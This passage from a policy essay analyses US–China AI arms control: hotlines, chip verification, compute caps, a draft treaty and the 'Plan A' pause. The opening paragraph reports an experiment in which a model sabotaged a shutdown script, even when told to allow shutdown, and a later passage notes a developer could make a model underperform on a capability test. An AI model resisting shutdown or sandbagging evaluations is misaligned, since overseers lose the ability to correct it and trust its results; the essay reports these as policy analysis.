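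They conclude that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. This may be true of an enemy's cyberattack, since a better model might find and repair the flaws first. But a better model does not help much if a country's own systems misbehave. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still bypassed the script in 7 of 100. The tests were contrived, but if the behaviour carried over to military systems, a larger lead in AI would not protect the leading country from it.

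### The argument that uncertainty favours cooperation

The engineer Eric Drexler reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025). He argues that neither side has good reason to be confident of winning, because neither knows what the next models will do, what its rival has developed or stolen, or how well any of it would work in a war. Intelligence agencies cannot remove this doubt. For example, Chinese hackers spent years inside important American infrastructure before American officials discovered the operation, known as Volt Typhoon, in 2023.

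Drexler also thinks that becoming confident could be dangerous, because a state that believed it was about to lose permanently might take extreme measures while it still could. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described. Drexler suggests that such a state might explode a nuclear weapon high above the sea near its rival's coast, which could wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone.

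Uncertainty favours cooperation in this way only if governments recognise it. In the earlier example, two rivals both refused a treaty if each was confident that it led. Drexler gives good reasons for them to be less confident, but Trump and Bessent speak as though the American lead were secure enough to base policy on. Beijing may also be counting on its own industry. Drexler's argument is therefore better as advice to governments than as a prediction of what they will do.

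A careful government also demands more inspection when it is unsure how powerful AI is. Drexler proposes "structured transparency", which would let inspectors confirm that a rival was keeping to a limit without showing them how its systems worked. He expects advanced AI to help build the secure software this requires. If he is right, an agreement that is too intrusive today may become acceptable later, but the two countries would have to wait for it while the race continued.

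In the nearer term, he proposes small steps that keep every option open, such as joint work on safety standards and verification methods. States could take these steps while still competing, and turn towards cooperation later if the risks became clearer. This part of his argument has held up well. The 2026 dialogue was meant to include an exchange of testing methods, and neither side had to slow its work to take part. But these steps could go on for years without leading to a limit, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have.

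### The problem of counting general-purpose AI

Another objection would remain even if both governments were honest and unsure who would win. Traditional arms control is poorly suited to general-purpose AI, according to papers published in 2025 by Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Negotiators could count battleships and missile silos, but with AI they would have no distinct military object to count.

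Negotiators could limit computing power instead, but the same amount produces more capable models as methods improve. Drexler notes that new algorithms have sharply reduced the computation needed to train and run models. If they halved the training compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer under a fixed ceiling could train a model that would once have needed eight times as much. The ceiling would still restrain the largest projects, but it would no longer prevent the ability that had worried the negotiators. They would have to lower it regularly, and each time they would argue again over who was ahead.

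This makes a treaty on "AI" in general almost hopeless, but it is a weaker objection to narrower rules. The Lima statement concerned one decision, so it did not require anyone to define a frontier model or count chips. Vaynman and Volpe recommend such rules for technologies that are hard to inspect, although a government can break them as soon as a crisis makes that worthwhile.

### Why a hotline is easier than a cap

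The two governments have sorted these measures fairly consistently by whom they would hold back.

| Measure | United States | China | Whom it would mainly hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2024 | Neither |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in 2026 | Agreed in 2026 | Neither |
| Restrictions on chip sales to China | Imposes them | Objects | China |
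| Global rules combined with shared technology | Opposes them | Proposes them | United States |

An incident channel helps both countries, whichever is ahead. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a runaway AI agent causes a crisis that would leave each country worse off by 5, in the units of the earlier example, and that a quick explanation through the channel would halve that chance. The channel is then worth 0.25 to each country. The confident leader still expects to gain 3.8 by racing, so it will refuse a ban that is worth nothing to it, but it has no reason to refuse the channel. If the countries come to fear accidents more, the channel becomes more valuable to them, even if neither changes its mind about the race.

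A hotline also avoids the worst problem of monitoring, which is that inspectors may learn what a government wants to hide. With a hotline, each government decides what to report. Neither has to trust the other to keep a long-term promise, and if one stops answering, the other loses a source of information but no weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

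The AI channel will still be harder to run than a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested setting the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI agent accidentally shutting down a hospital.

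Using the channel could also expose some secrets. To persuade China that an attack was accidental, American officials might have to explain which model was responsible, how it got in and why its safeguards failed. Chinese engineers could learn from a detailed explanation, but a vague one might look like a cover story for a deliberate attack. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The transparency–security trade-off is milder here because the reporting government can decide how much to reveal.

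The understanding on military decisions may be harder to keep than the promise to report accidents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. He warned that without a clear list of the decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike is technically involved in the decision, but may have no time to question it. A side that gave its officers more time would slow its own forces, and it could not easily tell whether its rival was doing the same.

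## Draft AI agreements of 2023–2026 and the objections they try to meet

Rivals cannot easily check whether a state keeps its promise to leave people in charge of military decisions, so researchers have looked for AI limits that rivals could check. Since 2023 they have proposed limits on particular military uses, on chips, on the size of training runs and on research itself. No government has adopted any of them. But each proposal has to settle some of the questions a real treaty would face, such as what to count, who inspects it and how a country can leave. Together they show what states would have to accept to meet the usual objections.

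### Limits on particular uses

Lamberth and Scharre begin with the objection that AI is too general to control. They agree that states cannot ban all military AI, but note that governments a century ago limited submarines, aircraft and gas shells without limiting engines or chemistry. Some of those rules failed because of how the weapons worked in battle, rather than because weapons such as submarines were hard to define. States could likewise ban one use of AI that they considered especially dangerous.

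Checking the ban would be harder, because an army can change its software as soon as the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre consider a device that continuously monitors a weapon's software and reports any change. A routine update just before a war might then look like cheating and make the crisis worse. Engineers could instead build the permitted program into the hardware so that it can't be changed, but then the army couldn't fix faults in it.

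States could also limit things that rivals can see. To prevent swarms of drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those without AI. Such a ban would be easier to check, but armies would also lose their ordinary remote-controlled drones, and few would accept that after the war in Ukraine. States could also agree on how crewless ships must behave near other vessels. Rivals could watch for violations, though an update could change the ships' behaviour overnight. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, finds that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons face severe political obstacles. Limits on particular uses therefore address the objection that AI is too general, but do little to reduce the fear of cheating.

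### Checking the chips

Limits on computing power can work even if some chips escape monitoring, because anyone breaking the limits would need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how developers had used their chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Developers would keep records showing which training run had produced the snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile large numbers of chips.

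Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and is using 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. Shavit wanted the checks to keep models, data and training methods private, so his scheme addresses states' fear of being inspected as well as their fear that others will cheat.

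The scheme covers training, but a finished model needs far fewer chips to run, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it. Lamberth and Scharre cite Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked onto an internet forum. A limit on training therefore has to take effect before anyone has made a dangerous model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put such a limit into treaty form, borrowing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

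### Threatened sabotage and layered checks

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of restraint that needs no treaty, which they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, which could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Governments would not have to admit inspectors or trust rivals to keep an agreement.

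But each government would have to judge from intelligence reports when a rival's project had gone too far. If it acted too early, it might start a war over a harmless project, and if it waited too long, sabotage might no longer work. The threat of sabotage also gives every state a reason to hide and fortify its data centres, which makes the judgement harder. States that relied on sabotage would therefore avoid negotiating under uncertainty, but they would have to deal with the same uncertainty during a crisis.

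*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, July 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If each check missed a violation half the time and the checks were fully independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But if a country hid a whole data centre, the checks on chips would all fail together. More checks also give inspectors more chances to learn secrets, which is the transparency–security trade-off again.

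Some of the tools for inspection already exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten methods into those a country can use alone, those that require access for inspectors, and those that require agreements about hardware. The first group includes satellites and other intelligence. For the second, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips are removed.

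Many hardware-based tools are still only proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists meters that measure a chip's work, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, enforcement built into chips, and checks that protect private information. None of these is yet reliable enough for a treaty. States could begin to verify where declared chips are, but they have no dependable way yet to verify what the chips are doing without exposing secrets.

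### Why a fixed cap loosens

Better verification would not stop a fixed cap on training compute from loosening as algorithms improve.

If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, after two years a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP permits a model that would have needed 9 times as much compute at the start. If they become 6 times more efficient each year, the cap permits a model that would have needed 36 times as much. To keep the same models out of reach, negotiators would have to divide the cap by 9 in the first case and by 36 in the second.

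| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP permits after two years, in the original terms | Cap that would keep the original effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |

Nobody knows exactly how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a threefold efficiency gain each year. It bases this on a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the necessary compute had halved about every 8 months. The study's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Progress can also come in jumps. The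 transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about 7 on its own.

A treaty could lower the cap automatically, but negotiators would still have to choose the rate. If they lowered it by a factor of 3 each year and the right factor was 6, the cap would be four times too loose after two years. If the right factor was 1.8, it would be almost three times too strict. Each correction would reopen the bargaining. The side with better algorithms would also get more from the same cap, and would have a reason to hide its methods from inspectors.

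Researchers disagree widely about where to cap training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which forbid training above a set limit. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, that thousandfold difference equals more than six years of algorithmic progress.

### A draft treaty that restricts research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set the lowest of these caps in their draft treaty of November 2025. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The ban would have covered some models already released, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

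Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, even at their full theoretical speed. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days.

The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) presents this as a way to fill the gap left by chip controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors would interview researchers, governments would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum, and larger training runs could use only approved methods. These measures would make the cap loosen more slowly,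 but they would require states to police ideas, and a few researchers with notebooks are much harder to find than a data centre.

Scher and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason to act early. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once someone has trained a dangerous one, a treaty has to control its use as well as its training. Delay would also let chips spread to more places. Training the model corresponds to the irreversible step in the land example. A government that expects AI to be useful and manageable would still see stopping as a large loss, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead.

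The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, and each could also verify the other independently. The council would approve surprise inspections, but its decisions to act would require consensus, which suggests either country could block an inspection of itself. In 1946 Baruch tried to deny suspected violators this kind of veto. The draft partly makes up for the veto by allowing any party to act on credible evidence of a violation. After trying sanctions and other peaceful means, a party could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb facilities, and the others would promise not to retaliate. This turns the threat of sabotage into a legal right, but a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might not keep its promise.

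A country could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and afterwards the other members could still attack any dangerous AI project it began. These terms address the fear that a rival will leave when it is ready to race. But they also remove most of the value of having the option to leave, which the exit treaty in the earlier example preserved.

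Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they outline a path that begins with joint declarations and moves on to secure channels between officials, advance notice of large training runs and then the cap. The US–China incident channel resembles one of the early steps.

### Plan A

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Unlike the draft treaty, the group's Plan A would let AI advance under supervision for several years before a pause. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the United States and China could carry out the plan without trusting each other.

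The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then use sales records and power consumption to find existing chips. The planners estimate that this would find 98.5% of them. These chips would go to licensed data centres that the other country could audit, using monitoring technology that the planners think would take one or two years to prepare. Companies could keep training and selling models below a shared capability limit, which both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, when models reached about the level of the best human experts, they would pause and use those models to work on making more advanced AI safe.

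A limit on capability would not loosen by itself as a compute cap does, although the two countries would have to agree on how to measure capability. Plan A also gives China a reason to sign, on the assumption that China would be losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

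The plan also has to allow for the 1.5% of chips that nobody finds. The planners calculate that a secret project using them would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, so the agreement should achieve its purpose before then. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. A breakthrough in algorithms would let a secret project gain that advantage sooner, and would also make a compute cap less effective.

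*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to ensure that, if the deal broke down, both countries would lose the computing power they had added under it. Each country could hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips, or each could build its data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China might build in Canada. Either arrangement would discourage cheating and sudden withdrawal, but the switches would require each government to let its rival turn off computers that its economy had come to depend on. The rival might threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. Scher and colleagues mention similar switches as a possible addition but leave them out of their draft.

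| Proposal | What it limits or counts | Who checks | What checking may reveal | After a breach | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on uses (Lamberth and Scharre) | Banned uses or visible features | Rivals watching from outside, or inspectors | Weaknesses in a weapon's software | The other side usually stops complying | No terms proposed |
| Chip records (Shavit) | Chips and the training they did | Inspectors who sample chips | Little, if the privacy methods work | Left to a treaty | Left to a treaty |
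| Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Bids for AI dominance | Intelligence agencies | Whatever spies can find | Sabotage | Nothing to leave |
| Layered checks (Baker and colleagues) | Large-scale training and use | Chips, attached devices and people | More as states add checks | Left to a treaty | Left to a treaty |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training compute, chips and research | An international body, the United States and China | Chip locations and training methods | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | 12 months' notice and loss of chips |
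| Plan A | Chips and model capability | American and Chinese auditors | Activity in each other's data centres | Loss of newly built computing power | The same loss |

### Short terms and the right to leave

A government that wants to keep its options open might prefer an agreement with an end date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year compute cap, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

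This postpones the hardest question until the parties know more, and a state that regrets signing is bound for only a few years. But a fixed cap would weaken over five years. If training became 3 times more efficient each year, developers under the cap could by the end train models that would originally have needed 243 times as much compute. Finke discusses when to raise the cap, but negotiators would have to keep lowering it just to preserve its effect. Finke also notes that companies that expected the agreement to end could spend its last months preparing to race.

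A regular review would let the parties correct the cap before the agreement ended. Scher and colleagues want a conference every three years, and would let the treaty's technical director tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The director could therefore respond quickly if algorithms improved unexpectedly, but the country that benefited from the looser threshold could restore it a month later by withholding approval.

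The two drafts set very different notice periods for withdrawal. Finke recommends four months, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time and members may need to respond to a country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues choose 12 months to give the other members time to make sure the departing country is no longer dangerous. A single period cannot serve both purposes well, because shortening it to help members respond to outsiders gives them less protection against each other.

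Notice of withdrawal also gives less warning than it appears to. A country can recruit engineers, plan data centres and prepare training data before announcing its withdrawal, and it will choose to leave when it is ready and its rival is unprepared. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider could develop frontier AI. That would prevent a country from leaving at the worst moment, but a government unsure of AI's value would then have to give up its options for the full five years.

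A pause may become harder to maintain even if no country leaves it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have many more chips. The leader would therefore have less time to discover the cheating and respond as the pause went on.

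In Gan's main example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could hold for 31.8 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries could not sustain an agreement at all. Plan A's pause would last about 60 months. Gan's figures depend on invented values, many of them from the AI Futures Project's own scenario. The model also leaves out the secrets that inspectors learn, which would make agreement harder. But Plan A's auditors would watch nearly all new chips, so a country that cheated might have to rely on a small hidden stock and progress more slowly than Gan assumes.

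### Permitting research or waiting for a trigger

States could allow research and limit only how widely developers release the results. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule barring developers from widely deploying a powerful model until evaluators have judged its risks to international security manageable. Governments would keep learning what AI can do, and the leading state would not have to stop its laboratories. But the restricted model would already exist, so a government could break the agreement almost immediately, leaving its rival very little time to respond. Scher and colleagues would instead let people use existing models but restrict research towards more capable ones. This gives more warning of a breach but requires a much larger sacrifice.

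A pause that begins only after an agreed event may be easier for a sceptical government to accept. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will ever reach the trigger, its expected loss is a tenth of what it would be if the pause were certain. A more worried government could sign the same text because it expects the pause to happen. Plan A, for example, would begin its pause when models match the best human experts.

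The parties would need to recognise the event when it happened. A developer could make its model perform badly on the test, and results also depend on the software around a model, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores showed. Finke considers using AI accidents as evidence about whether to relax a limit, but notes that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents deliberately. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 were attributed to malicious actors.

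A trigger also postpones the restrictions until the parties know who is ahead. By the time a model matches the best human experts, one country will probably be in the lead, and it will have the most to lose by stopping. It may then dispute the test or use its right to withdraw.
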